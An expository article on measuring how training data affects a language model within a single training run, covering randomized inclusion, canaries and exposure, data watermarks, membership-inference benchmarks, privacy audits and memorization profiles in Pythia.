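# Randomizing training data within one language-model run instead of training a separate control

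## Control runs and why experimenters want to do without them

A large language model is a program that continues text, and most of what it can do comes from the text its developers trained it on. Researchers often want to know how a particular body of text affected a model, such as a collection of chemistry papers or a few thousand stories about treacherous robots. The cleanest way to find out is to train one model with that text and an otherwise identical model without it, then compare them. For the largest models, the second training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so researchers have looked for ways to make the comparison within a single run by changing some of the data and leaving the rest alone. This approach uses the logic of randomized trials in medicine. Its main difficulty also occurs in those trials, where treating one subject can affect another, as when vaccinating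 one person protects others.

### How pretraining works

Pretraining, the longest stage of training, starts from a very large collection of documents such as web pages, scientific papers and computer code. Software cuts each document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which start at random values. Given some text, the weights determine a probability for each possible next token.

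The loss measures how far a prediction missed. In the notation of *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026), the loss on a single token is

−log p(xₖ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₖ),

where x₁ to xₖ are the tokens so far and xₖ₊₁ is the token that actually follows. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69. At one in a hundred it is 4.6, and at certainty it is zero. Loss is in this sense the model's surprise at a text. Averaged over a document's tokens, it also gives researchers a simple outcome to measure, because a model usually finds a document less surprising after training on it.

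Training lowers the loss in many small steps by a procedure called gradient descent. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes the loss as a landscape where each step moves the weights downhill in the steepest direction, and a number called the learning rate sets the length of the step. Each step uses a batch of text rather than one document. In the lecture slides *Large Language Models*, Wollowski (2024) explains that weights adjusted after each item may fluctuate, so the procedure averages the errors over the whole batch and makes one adjustment.

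The 6.9-billion-weight models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI shapes a model's behaviour, were pretrained on 500 billion tokens. Each step used about 4.2 million tokens, so pretraining took roughly 119,000 steps. The learning rate rose to 0.0003 over the first 1% of steps, then fell along a cosine curve to 0.000012, a twenty-fifth of its peak. A document near the end of pretraining therefore produces much smaller weight updates than it would have earlier.

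Developers save checkpoints during training. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) treat a checkpoint as the model's weights at an intermediate step, and they also ask for the optimizer's state. This state is the record of recent adjustments that the training software uses to compute the next one. Anyone who has both, plus the data in its original order, can restart training from that point and repeat the next stretch, or change the data first and see how the result differs.

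Pretraining now happens in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the three that the Allen Institute for AI used to build its open model family of the same name: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and a last stage that extends the model to long documents. Post-training then turns the result into an assistant. The institute released all the intermediate checkpoints, which few developers of large models do.

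### What a control run is and what it costs

A run is one complete training of a model, from initial to final weights. A treatment is a deliberate change to the training data, such as adding, removing, editing or tagging documents. A control run is a second run that is the same as the first except that it omits the treatment. It uses the same architecture, number of steps and learning-rate schedule, and ideally the same seed, which is the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Any difference between the two finished models is then due to the treatment or to randomness the experimenter did not hold fixed.

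Researchers have used experiments of this kind to study reasoning, memorization, safety and the deliberate poisoning of training data. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) praise these experiments for their conceptual simplicity and scientific rigor but say that cost severely limits their use. Occasionally a control run already exists. Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained OLMo-2-1B, a public model with 1.5 billion weights, with their own changes to the data and used the original as the control. This works only when a developer has published the model, the data and the full training recipe.

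At small scale, a second run is cheap. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) lists 790 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one training chip) for training a 1.7-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens, and 6,300 GPU-hours for training a 3-billion-weight model on 500 billion tokens. For the larger models in *Alignment Pretraining*, a run including post-training took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $35,000 at $1.75 an hour, and a university group can pay for several runs at that price.

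Costs climb steeply for larger models. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, from the start of training to the evaluation of the post-trained model, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), pretraining alone used about 1.05 million GPU-hours and 1,423 megawatt-hours of electricity. Leading commercial systems are much larger. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took 246 million GPU-hours and $490 million to train. That estimate could be far off because it rests partly on vague public statements by xAI, but even half that cost would put a control run beyond any academic budget.

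Spending has grown since Grok 4. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That money covers far more than training runs, so it doesn't show what a single run costs, but it suggests that the price has risen.

A large laboratory could afford a control run for a finished model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that the final runs of all the models it released took only about a tenth of that. But each control run measures the effect of only one treatment or one bundle of treatments. A laboratory that wants to test twenty parts of its data separately needs twenty more runs, and each uses computing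 that could go to experiments that might improve the next product.

Developers often save compute by using small models for both halves of the comparison. While choosing data for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues found that small models score no better than chance on some tasks, and that the differences between them can be too small to distinguish from noise in the test. If neither small model can do a task, comparing them doesn't show how the data affects a large model that can.

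### Potential outcomes and random assignment

Statisticians usually describe comparisons like these in terms of potential outcomes. The things that either receive the treatment or go without it are called units. In a drug trial the units are patients, and in a training run they might be documents, facts, professions or stretches of training. Each unit i has two potential outcomes: Yᵢ(1), the outcome if it received the treatment, and Yᵢ(0), the outcome if it did not. The effect of the treatment on that unit is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0).

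A patient either takes a drug or does not, so nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient. The statistician Paul Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference", as Athey and Imbens (2016) recall in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*. Language models are a partial exception. A developer can observe the second outcome with a control run, which starts from the same initial weights and leaves out the treatment, but this requires training the model a second time.

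Without that second run, the way forward is to study many units at once and settle for an average. The average treatment effect over n units is

τ = (1/n) Σᵢ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)].

The natural estimate of τ is the mean outcome of the treated units minus the mean outcome of the untreated ones. Its accuracy depends on how the treated units were chosen. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) simulates 500 patients and a treatment that does harm on average, with a true effect close to −0.5. A "perfect doctor" foresees each patient's response and treats only those the treatment will not hurt. The treated patients then average 2.17 points more than the rest, which makes the treatment look very beneficial. A "clueless doctor" who flips a coin for each patient gets a difference of −0.55, close to the true effect.

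The coin works because the result of a flip doesn't depend on anything about the patient. Severe and mild cases end up in both groups in similar proportions, and so does every other trait, including the ones nobody thought to record. Training documents need to be chosen at random for the same reason. If a developer adds the best-written documents to the training data and leaves out the rest, the model will have a lower loss on the added ones, but partly because clear prose is easier to predict whether or not a model has trained on it.

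Random assignment also lets experimenters estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one they observed. Athey and Imbens illustrate this with a job-training programme that enrolled 185 of 445 people at random. Participants later earned $1,790 more on average than non-participants. Athey and Imbens shuffled the labels "participant" and "non-participant" among the 445 people many times and recalculated the difference each time. Only 0.44% of the shuffles gave a difference at least as large in either direction. The method doesn't assume that the data follow a particular distribution, and it applies directly to documents randomly included in or excluded from a training set.

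By writing Yᵢ(1) and Yᵢ(0), we have assumed that a unit's outcome depends on its own treatment and not on any other unit's, which statisticians call the assumption of no interference. The assumption fails for flu shots, an example from *A First Course in Causal Inference*, because my friends' shots lower my own chance of flu even if I don't get one. Once interference is possible, each unit has a potential outcome for every pattern of treatment across the group. There are 2ⁿ such patterns for n units, or 1,024 for ten units. As *Central limit theorems via Stein's method for randomized experiments under interference* (2018) points out, the average treatment effect as defined above then has no definite value, and statisticians have to say which patterns they are comparing.

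### Three ways to use a single run

If the unit of randomization is the whole model, a single run is like a clinical trial with one patient, and randomization cannot provide a comparison group. The designs that omit a control run therefore all randomize a smaller unit.

In one design, the experimenter lists the eligible documents and randomly chooses which ones enter the training data. The model never trains on the rest, which are called held-out documents. After the run, the experimenter compares the model's average loss on the two groups. Often the documents are canaries, texts that researchers write and insert so that they can measure the effect later. The experimenter can also randomly choose which documents to edit, repeat or translate. This design is the closest to a drug trial, and chance differences between the groups tend to be small because there can be thousands or millions of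 documents.

An experimenter can also change the data only in a stretch near the end of the run. In the stronger version, the experimenter forks the run by going back to a checkpoint and training a second branch on altered data, so that the original branch serves as the control. Nadkarni and colleagues describe a general method for doing this, in which the experimenter picks the test questions, finds documents that seem relevant to them, modifies those documents, and retrains from the checkpoint just before. In the best-known experiment of this type, researchers swapped the gender of pronouns late in training.

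A fork costs a fraction of what a control run does. Midtraining the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model took about a day and a half, including evaluation, with two branches running in parallel on 512 GPUs each. Another such branch would take roughly 18,000 GPU-hours and cost about $37,000, at the same $2 per GPU-hour used to calculate the $2.75 million figure.

The weaker version, without a second branch, compares the model before and after the altered stretch of training. *A First Course in Causal Inference* warns that someone whose headache fades after an aspirin has not observed both potential outcomes, because the person before the pill and the person after it count as two different units, and the headache might have faded anyway. Similarly, a model late in training keeps improving whatever the experimenter does, and its learning rate is usually falling at the same time.

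An experimenter can try to avoid a separate control run by using control tokens, which are markers placed before pieces of training text and reused later in prompts. Suppose half the documents carry one marker and half another, and only the first half receives the treatment. A prompt that opens with the first marker should then produce the behaviour the model learned from the treated text, and a prompt that opens with the second should produce the behaviour it learned from the untreated text, so one set of weights supplies both the treatment and the control. Researchers developed this technique, called conditional training, to steer models rather than to run experiments on them. Its use as a substitute for a control run depends on the model keeping what it learns from the two sets of documents separate, which the training procedure does not guarantee.

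### One set of weights

Unlike patients in a drug trial, who have separate bodies, the documents in a training run share one model. Every batch mixes treated and untreated text, and the training software averages the errors into one adjustment to the model's weights. The adjusted weights then affect the loss on every document, including the held-out ones, so treating one document can directly affect the outcome for another.

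Suppose an experimenter has a thousand articles about an invented country and adds a random half of them to the training data. A model trained on none of them would have an average loss of 3.0 on such articles. After the run, the loss is 2.2 on the included articles and 2.5 on the held-out ones. The held-out loss fell too because those articles mention the same cities, rulers and wars that the model learned about from the included half. Comparing the two groups within the run gives an effect of 0.3, but a control run would show that the loss on the included articles fell by 0.8. The within-run comparison therefore misses more than half of the effect, even with perfect randomization. It can also overstate the benefit if learning the included articles makes the model worse on the held-out ones.

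The size of this spillover has to be measured, and it varies with the treatment. It should be larger for articles about one country, which share a great deal, than for random strings of characters, since memorizing one string teaches a model little that would help with the next. Bordt and Pawelczyk placed ten different experiments in one run and found that the interactions between them were negligible, though the ten concerned quite different skills and together changed only 1.8% of the training data.

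Some outcomes are properties of the whole model and cannot be measured separately for individual documents. A model has one overall level of skill at mathematics and one general readiness to refuse dangerous requests, and every document in the run, treated or not, helps shape both. Randomly splitting the documents therefore provides no untreated group for measuring these outcomes.

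## Random inclusion: comparing documents a model saw with documents it might have seen

In the simplest single-run design, a coin flip decides whether each document in a pool enters the training data. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a randomized trial in which inclusion is the treatment.

Write Aᵢ = 1 if document i went in and Aᵢ = 0 if it stayed out, and let Yᵢ be the finished model's loss on it. With n₁ included documents and n₀ held-out ones, the estimate is the difference in means:

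τ̂ = (1/n₁) Σ_{i: Aᵢ=1} Yᵢ − (1/n₀) Σ_{i: Aᵢ=0} Yᵢ.

A negative value means the model predicts the included documents better than the held-out ones. Because coin flips determined which documents were included, those documents are a random sample of the pool, and their average estimates what the whole pool would average if it were included. Likewise, the average for the held-out documents estimates what the pool would average if it were excluded.

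The estimate will have some error in any one run, but the errors average out to zero over repeated coin flips. *A First Course in Causal Inference* traces this result to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1923, along with a confidence interval that tends to be wider than necessary. The usual standard error is √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀), where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the losses in each group and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of documents. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the standard error is 0.35 with four documents per group and 0.007 with ten thousand.

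Because all the losses come from the same trained model, the estimate measures only the effect of a document's own inclusion, with the other documents included or left out by coin flip. Even and colleagues prove that the estimate still converges to the correct value as the pool of documents grows, provided that swapping any single document barely changes the model's losses on the others.

### A randomization test on eight documents

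Suppose the pool holds eight documents and the coin happens to pick four. The losses here are invented.

| Document | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | in | out | in | in | out | out | in | out |
| Loss | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

The included documents have an average loss of 2.4 and the held-out ones 2.875, a difference of −0.475. Training may have lowered the loss, or the coin flips may have happened to assign easier documents to the included group.

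To find out how plausible the second explanation is, assume that each of the eight documents would have had the same loss however the coins fell. We can then relabel the documents and recompute the difference. There are 70 equally likely ways to choose four documents out of eight. Swapping D for F gives −0.525, swapping D for B gives −0.625, and every other relabelling gives a difference higher than the real one, −0.475. Three of the 70, including the real one, are therefore at least as low as −0.475, which gives a p-value of 0.043. Counting equally large differences in the other direction doubles it to 0.086.

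Even if the two groups separated perfectly, the one-sided p-value could not fall below 1 in 70, so a real experiment needs more documents. A thousand documents have too many possible relabellings to list, so a computer tries a random sample of them, as Athey and Imbens did with the job-training data.

The shuffle assumes Ronald Fisher's null hypothesis, that the effect is zero for every unit. *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) contrasts this with Neyman's less strict hypothesis, that the average effect is zero. If training lowered the loss on half the documents and raised it by the same amount on the rest, the average effect would be zero, as Neyman's hypothesis requires, but Fisher's hypothesis would be false.

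### How much one document matters

Including a document once has a small effect on a large model. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, studied Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public text collection called the Pile, which has a held-out test portion. They tried to guess from the losses which documents had been in training, a task called membership inference. The usual score, AUC, is the probability that a method ranks a random included document as more likely to have been in training than a random held-out one, so 0.5 is chance. For the 12-billion-weight model, using the loss alone gave an AUC of 0.513 across the Pile.

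Most of the noise arises because some documents are harder to predict than others. Subtracting a second model's loss on the same document removes part of this noise, and doing so raised the score to 0.558. *Causal Inference* (2017) describes the general method, which is to predict each outcome from the unit's other traits with a regression and compare the residuals. Scores this low are too weak to support confident claims about a single document, but an average over thousands can still detect a small shift. Repetition also makes the effect much larger. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages at random and got an AUC of 0.54 for passages that appeared once and 0.996 for those that appeared 64 times.

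A held-out document may not be entirely new to the model either. Duan and colleagues found that the average held-out Wikipedia text shared 32.5% of its seven-word sequences with the training data, compared with 76.9% for computer code from GitHub. Such overlap shrinks the measured difference, as it did for the articles about the invented country.

Deleting the held-out documents that overlap most with the training data undoes the randomization, because the filter acts on only one of the groups. Even and colleagues found this problem in subsets of the Pile where deduplication had made the two groups differ. On the arXiv, GitHub and PubMed Central subsets, the raw comparison suggested substantial memorization, but most of the apparent effect disappeared once they corrected for the difference. An experimenter who wants to remove duplicates should remove them from the whole pool before randomly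 assigning documents to groups.

### Canaries and exposure

The method began in privacy research. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a small network on five megabytes of financial news plus one extra sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120". When they typed the sentence up to "078-", the model produced the remaining digits.

They wanted a way to measure such memorization, and raw loss would not do. A decent model of English finds "Mary had a little lamb" less surprising than "correct horse battery staple" even if it trained only on the second. So they drew the secret part of each canary at random from a known set R of possibilities, trained the model, and ranked the inserted canary against all the alternatives from least to most surprising. Exposure converts the rank into bits:

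exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank).

In one test the canary was "The random number is 281265017", one of a billion nine-digit possibilities. It had the lowest total loss of these, 14.63 bits, so its exposure was the maximum, log₂(10⁹), or about 30. The runner-up, which differed by one digit, had a loss of 18.56 bits.

Here the experimenter randomizes the content of the text rather than whether to include it. The held-out texts are the other strings that could have been chosen, and the experimenter can generate as many as needed. If the model learned nothing about the canary, every rank is equally likely, so its rank divided by |R|, the number of possible strings, is the p-value of a randomization test. Exposure is the negative base-2 logarithm of that p-value, so a canary reaches an exposure of 10 by luck about once in a thousand tries.

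Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, the Google model that suggests sentence endings in email. They inserted canaries between one and 10,000 times into a training set of a billion sequences. They measured no memorization of the rarest canaries, and even those inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10. By contrast, a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorized a canary that appeared four times.

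A secret can have high exposure even if the model wouldn't produce it unprompted. After "The random number is", the small model's most likely next digit was 0, though the canary began with 2. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which uses the same formula on fine-tuned models, therefore measures recovery separately. It also compares against a model fine-tuned without the canaries, because ranking them can't show whether they changed performance on ordinary tasks.

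### Watermarks as proof of training

Authors and publishers want to show that a company trained on their work, usually without knowing what else was in the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that a news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article. If a model never trained on the number, the chance that the number ranks among the top k of the |X| possible numbers is at most k/|X|. To keep the risk of a false accusation to 1%, the publisher needs the true number to rank in the top 1%.

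The published text must be drawn at random, and it must not influence anything else in the training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and might equally have written about Leo Osborne. A model trained on the web but not on the novels would still assign a much higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because reviews and fan pages contain the name. A meaningless string hidden in a web page's code avoids this problem because people are unlikely to quote it.

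In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) appended a random string to a set of documents, trained small models, and compared the loss on that string with the loss on other random strings. Marking more documents improved detection, but only slightly beyond about 200. Longer strings also helped because their average losses vary less by chance.

A second watermark replaced letters with near-identical characters from other alphabets. It got weaker when several owners used the technique at once, because the model's loss fell on odd spellings in general, including the unused alternatives. Watermarks made of random strings hardly interfered with one another.

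The same authors found a natural version of the experiment in BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights. Its training data contained hashes, which are strings of effectively random characters that software computes from files. The model reliably assigned higher probability to hashes that occurred more than 90 times than to freshly generated ones, and the effect was also strong for one 128-character hash that occurred only 12 times. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) turned this into a general method for models that are already trained. They found tens of thousands of hashes, shortened web addresses and similar strings in public training sets, and anyone can generate new ones for comparison.

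These tests need the model's token probabilities, which many companies don't provide. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) instead make randomly chosen pairs of words occur together more often in a dataset, then look for those pairs in the model's output. They detected the mark at p < 0.01 even when marked text made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning data. One-run privacy audits also use random insertion, but to put a lower bound on how much a training procedure leaks.

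### When the test detects the date

Many researchers have tried to test whether a model was trained on particular texts without randomly choosing which texts to include. They usually treat texts older than the model as the included group and newer texts as the held-out group. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, pairs Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 with pages about events after the start of 2023.

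Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed the flaw in this by attacking such benchmarks without using a language model. On WikiMIA, a classifier that only counted words identified 94.7% of the older pages while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones. The best published method that used a language model identified 43.2% at the same error rate. Merely checking whether a page mentioned a date after 2022 identified 52.3%.

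The blind classifiers scored higher on all eight benchmarks in the study, sometimes narrowly. One benchmark was designed to avoid the problem by comparing arXiv papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. But GPT-4 came out that March, and the newer papers were about 25 times as likely to contain its name or a template marker from a conference with a March deadline. *SoK* (2024) likewise found strong differences between the groups in all six after-the-fact datasets it examined. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore not evidence of memorization, because differences in date alone could produce it.

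### Correcting for the missing coin flip

Outsiders auditing a commercial model usually can't randomize which documents it trains on, and the developer may not have done so either. In *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) study how much an auditor can still learn in this situation. They start with a program that ignores its training data and so leaks nothing. If the known training texts are books published before 2020 and the comparison texts are books published after 2023, an auditor can still tell the groups apart by vocabulary and topic, and a naive audit would mistake this difference for a leak.

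Their correction comes from observational medicine, where doctors rather than coins choose who gets treated. The propensity score π(x) is the probability that a text x belongs to the training group, judging by the text alone. A separate classifier estimates it without looking at the audited model. On a logarithmic scale, the evidence that a text was in training splits into two parts:

log-odds given text and model = log[π(x)/(1 − π(x))] + the model's contribution.

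The auditor guesses which texts were in training and counts the correct guesses. To remove the evidence that comes from the text itself, Cebere and colleagues discard guesses at random, and discard more of them when the text alone makes the answer easier to guess. They keep every guess on a text with π = 0.5, a quarter of those with π = 0.8, and about one in a hundred with π = 0.99.

The audit measures leakage as a number μ, defined using two bell curves whose centres lie μ standard deviations apart. Deciding whether a text was in the training data is at least as hard as deciding which of the two curves a random value was drawn from. When μ = 0, the curves coincide and the model leaks nothing. The audit reports a lower bound, which the true μ very probably exceeds.

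In their language experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2-small, a model with 124 million weights, on Wikipedia text for up to 200 passes. A second copy of GPT-2 generated the comparison passages. Six classifiers could partly distinguish real passages from generated ones, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.68, and each yielded its own corrected bound.

| Passes over the data | Corrected lower bound on μ | Without correction |
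|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.172–0.211 | 0.725 |
| 75 | 0.498–0.577 | 1.399 |
| 150 | 0.670–0.758 | 1.856 |

Leaving out the correction inflates the bound to roughly two and a half to four times its corrected value. The corrected bound still rises with further training, as one would expect from a model that is memorizing more.

The image experiment tested classifiers of small photographs and used computer-generated pictures as the comparison group. When training adjusted only a final layer of 20,500 weights on top of a fixed network, the corrected bound was between 0.029 and 0.083. Training all 66.9 million weights from scratch gave a corrected bound between 0.576 and 0.622.

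Neither result shows directly that the corrected numbers are right, but two other experiments give more direct evidence. On an artificial problem with a known μ of 2/3, the uncorrected bound rose above the true value as the groups became more different, while the corrected bounds stayed valid. Even and colleagues tested a related correction, which reweights the comparison texts, by fine-tuning a small Pythia model on some of the titles of White House statements from the Biden years. The training titles seemed easy to distinguish from titles from Trump's second term, with an AUC above 0.95. The correction lowered the AUC to about 0.6, close to the score for the comparison with held-out Biden titles.

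The correction accounts only for differences between the groups that the classifier detects. The audit counts any difference the classifier misses as leakage. Cebere and colleagues recommend publishing the classifier so that critics can try to build a better one, but nobody can prove that it detects every difference.

The method also needs some texts that could plausibly have come from either group. Cebere and colleagues tried it on Enron emails, which are in the Pile, with a collection of spam as the comparison. The classifiers distinguished the two almost perfectly, with AUCs close to 0.98, and the corrected bound fell to zero. A bound of zero does not show how much, if anything, the model memorized.

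## Training order as the random assignment

An ordinary training run contains a randomized experiment even if nobody planned one. Developers usually shuffle their documents before pretraining, so chance determines when the model trains on each document. Halfway through, the model has trained on a random half of the data, and the other half can serve as a control group until the model trains on it.

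Economists call this arrangement a staggered rollout. *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2021) studies one in Chicago, where police officers took a training course on randomly assigned dates. On any given day, an analyst can compare officers who have taken the course with those still waiting for it.

After a single pass through the data, the model has trained on every document, so the shuffle leaves no untreated group. Comparing early documents with late ones in the finished model measures only the effect of training on a document late instead of early. To measure the effect of training on a document compared with not training on it, researchers need checkpoints saved during the run or texts that the developer held out permanently.

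### Subtracting the trend

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, use checkpoints to measure memorization, which they define as the effect of training on a text on the model's ability to predict that same text. Let G(x) be the step at which the model trains on text x, with G(x) = ∞ if it never does. Let Y_c(x; g) be the loss on x at checkpoint c if the model trains on x at step g. The quantity they want is

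τ(g, c) = E[Y_c(x; g) − Y_c(x; ∞) | G(x) = g].

This is the average effect of training on the texts in batch g, measured at checkpoint c. A negative value means memorization. (Lesci and colleagues use log-probability instead of loss, which reverses the sign.) We can observe the first term but not the second, which is the loss the same texts would have had if the model had not trained on them.

The simplest solution is to use the difference in means again, with held-out texts at the same checkpoint as the controls:

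τ̂_diff = Ȳ_c(g) − Ȳ_c(∞).

This estimator is unbiased if the batch and the held-out texts are random draws from the same pool, but a batch may still happen to contain unusually easy or difficult texts.

The difference-in-differences estimator also uses each group's loss at the last checkpoint before the model trained on the batch:

τ̂_did = [Ȳ_c(g) − Ȳ_{g−1}(g)] − [Ȳ_c(∞) − Ȳ_{g−1}(∞)].

Here is an example with invented losses.

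| | Before training on the batch | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 2.50 | 2.30 | −0.20 |
| Held-out texts | 2.56 | 2.44 | −0.12 |

The loss on the batch fell by 0.20, but the loss on the held-out texts also fell by 0.12 over the same period because the model was improving in general. The estimated effect is −0.20 − (−0.12) = −0.08. The simple difference at the later checkpoint, 2.30 − 2.44 = −0.14, overstates the effect because the loss on the batch was already 0.06 lower than on the held-out texts before the model trained on it.

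The method depends on two assumptions. Parallel trends means that, without training on the batch, its average loss would have changed by the same amount as the held-out loss. For any two checkpoints c and c′ from g − 1 onwards,

E[Y_c(x; ∞) − Y_c′(x; ∞) | G(x) = g] = E[Y_c(x; ∞) − Y_c′(x; ∞) | G(x) = ∞].

The groups may start at different levels as long as they would have moved together. No anticipation means that training on a batch has no effect before it happens. For every checkpoint c before g,

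E[Y_c(x; g) | G(x) = g] = E[Y_c(x; ∞) | G(x) = g].

People can violate the no-anticipation assumption by changing their behaviour when they hear that a programme is coming. A model gets no advance notice of its training data, but it may train on a near-copy of a text before the text itself. Lesci and colleagues reduced this risk by studying models trained on deduplicated data.

Random timing makes parallel trends much easier to defend. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, show that when starting dates are random, the standard difference-in-differences estimator is unbiased for a particular weighted average of the effects. The simple difference is then also unbiased, so the choice between them depends on precision. If every loss has the same variance and a text's losses at the two checkpoints have correlation ρ,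 the variance of difference-in-differences is 2(1 − ρ) times that of the simple difference, so difference-in-differences is more precise when ρ exceeds 0.5. A text that is difficult at one checkpoint is usually difficult at the other, so ρ should be high. At ρ = 0.99, the standard error of difference-in-differences is about a seventh of that of the simple difference.

Roth and Sant'Anna subtract only a fraction β of the earlier gap. β = 0 gives the simple difference, and β = 1 gives difference-in-differences. Any β gives an unbiased estimate under random timing, and the best value depends on how well earlier outcomes predict later ones. In the example, β = 0.9 would give −0.14 + 0.9 × 0.06 = −0.086. For the Chicago police course, choosing the weights from the data made standard errors between 1.4 and 8.4 times smaller than those of an existing difference-in-differences method.

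Lesci and colleagues took their controls from the Pile's held-out portion. Batches the model has not reached yet could also serve as controls, and they come from the same shuffle as the treated batches. Roth and Sant'Anna make a similar case for comparing only units that eventually receive the treatment. They cite a study of US social security offices in which some characteristics predicted whether an office would close, but none consistently predicted when. However, the supply of unseen batches shrinks as training proceeds, and none are left at the end.

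### Memorization profiles in Pythia

Pythia's developers released the exact training order and a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps, so the models are well suited to this method. Each step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Lesci and colleagues sampled 100 sequences from each block of 1,000 steps, plus 2,000 held-out sequences, and measured the model's loss on them at every regular checkpoint. Their main analysis stops at step 95,000, about where the first pass through the deduplicated data ends.

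Lesci and colleagues call the grid of estimates for every combination of block and checkpoint a memorization profile. With 95 blocks, 4,560 cells pair a block with a later checkpoint. If training had no effect, about 228 of these cells would still look significant at the usual 5% level, so the researchers used confidence intervals that hold for all the cells at once.

At the first checkpoint after a block, memorization was stronger early in training than late, and it rose and fell with the learning rate. The model may have trained on a sampled sequence up to 1,000 steps before that checkpoint, so this "instantaneous" effect includes some forgetting. At later checkpoints, larger models retained more. The 70-million-weight model showed no lasting memorization, and in the others the effect levelled off about 25,000 steps after training on the block. By step 95,000, many earlier blocks no longer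 showed a significant effect, and the most recent blocks showed the strongest effects.

Lesci and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate makes a model learn new information strongly but also overwrite old information. If so, part of the apparent effect of model size may come from the learning rate. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) report in *Pythia* that the 70-million-weight model used a learning rate of 0.001, the 410-million-weight model 0.0003, and the 12-billion-weight model 0.00012. The smallest model's rate was therefore more than eight times the largest model's.

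The profiles had similar shapes across model sizes, and the 410-million-weight model's profile predicted the 12-billion-weight model's fairly well. That would help developers forecast memorization before paying for a large run. However, every Pythia model trained on the same data in the same order, so some of the agreement may come from quirks of particular blocks.

With only 100 sequences per block, an estimate can be non-significant even if the model still remembers some of the block. A much larger test found traces of order throughout training. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) wanted a way for developers to prove that someone else's product uses their model. They computed the rank correlation between each training sequence's position in the run and the probability the suspect model assigns to it. If the developer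 shuffled the data and the suspect model is independent, any correlation is due to chance, whatever the documents contain. The shuffle test on eight documents follows the same logic, with coin flips instead of training positions.

Sequences seen later in training were more probable, but the correlations between training order and probability were only between 0.001 and 0.1. A correlation of 0.01 is about ten standard errors from zero with a million sequences, and one standard error with ten thousand. As a check, Kuditipudi and colleagues compared the training order of one 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model with the probabilities from another Pythia model of the same size, trained separately in a different order. The correlation was close to zero.

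The test also exposed a mistake in the public record of one model's training data. Lesci and colleagues had left out the 2.8-billion-parameter model because its checkpoints didn't seem to match its documented data order. Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that the supposedly deduplicated version of this model had trained on the data with duplicates.

### The finding that order hardly matters

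Biderman and colleagues, who developed Pythia, had reached a different conclusion. They expected the model to memorize later documents more, and tested this on the first 64 tokens of every training sequence. They gave the model the first 32 tokens and counted the sequence as memorized if the model's most likely continuation matched the next 32 exactly.

If memorized sequences occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per batch, the number k in each batch follows a Poisson distribution:

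P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!.

In a plot for the 12-billion-weight model, the observed counts fit this distribution extremely well, both with and without deduplication. Biderman and colleagues concluded that training order has little effect on memorization, and that developers can't prevent sensitive texts from being memorized by moving them to the beginning or end of training.

Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different measures of memorization and different statistics. An exact match of 32 tokens is a strict test. If training makes every token in a text somewhat more likely but doesn't change which token is most likely at each position, the count of exact matches stays the same. When they replaced log-probability with the share of tokens the model predicted correctly, most of the immediate effect in the 410-million-weight model disappeared.

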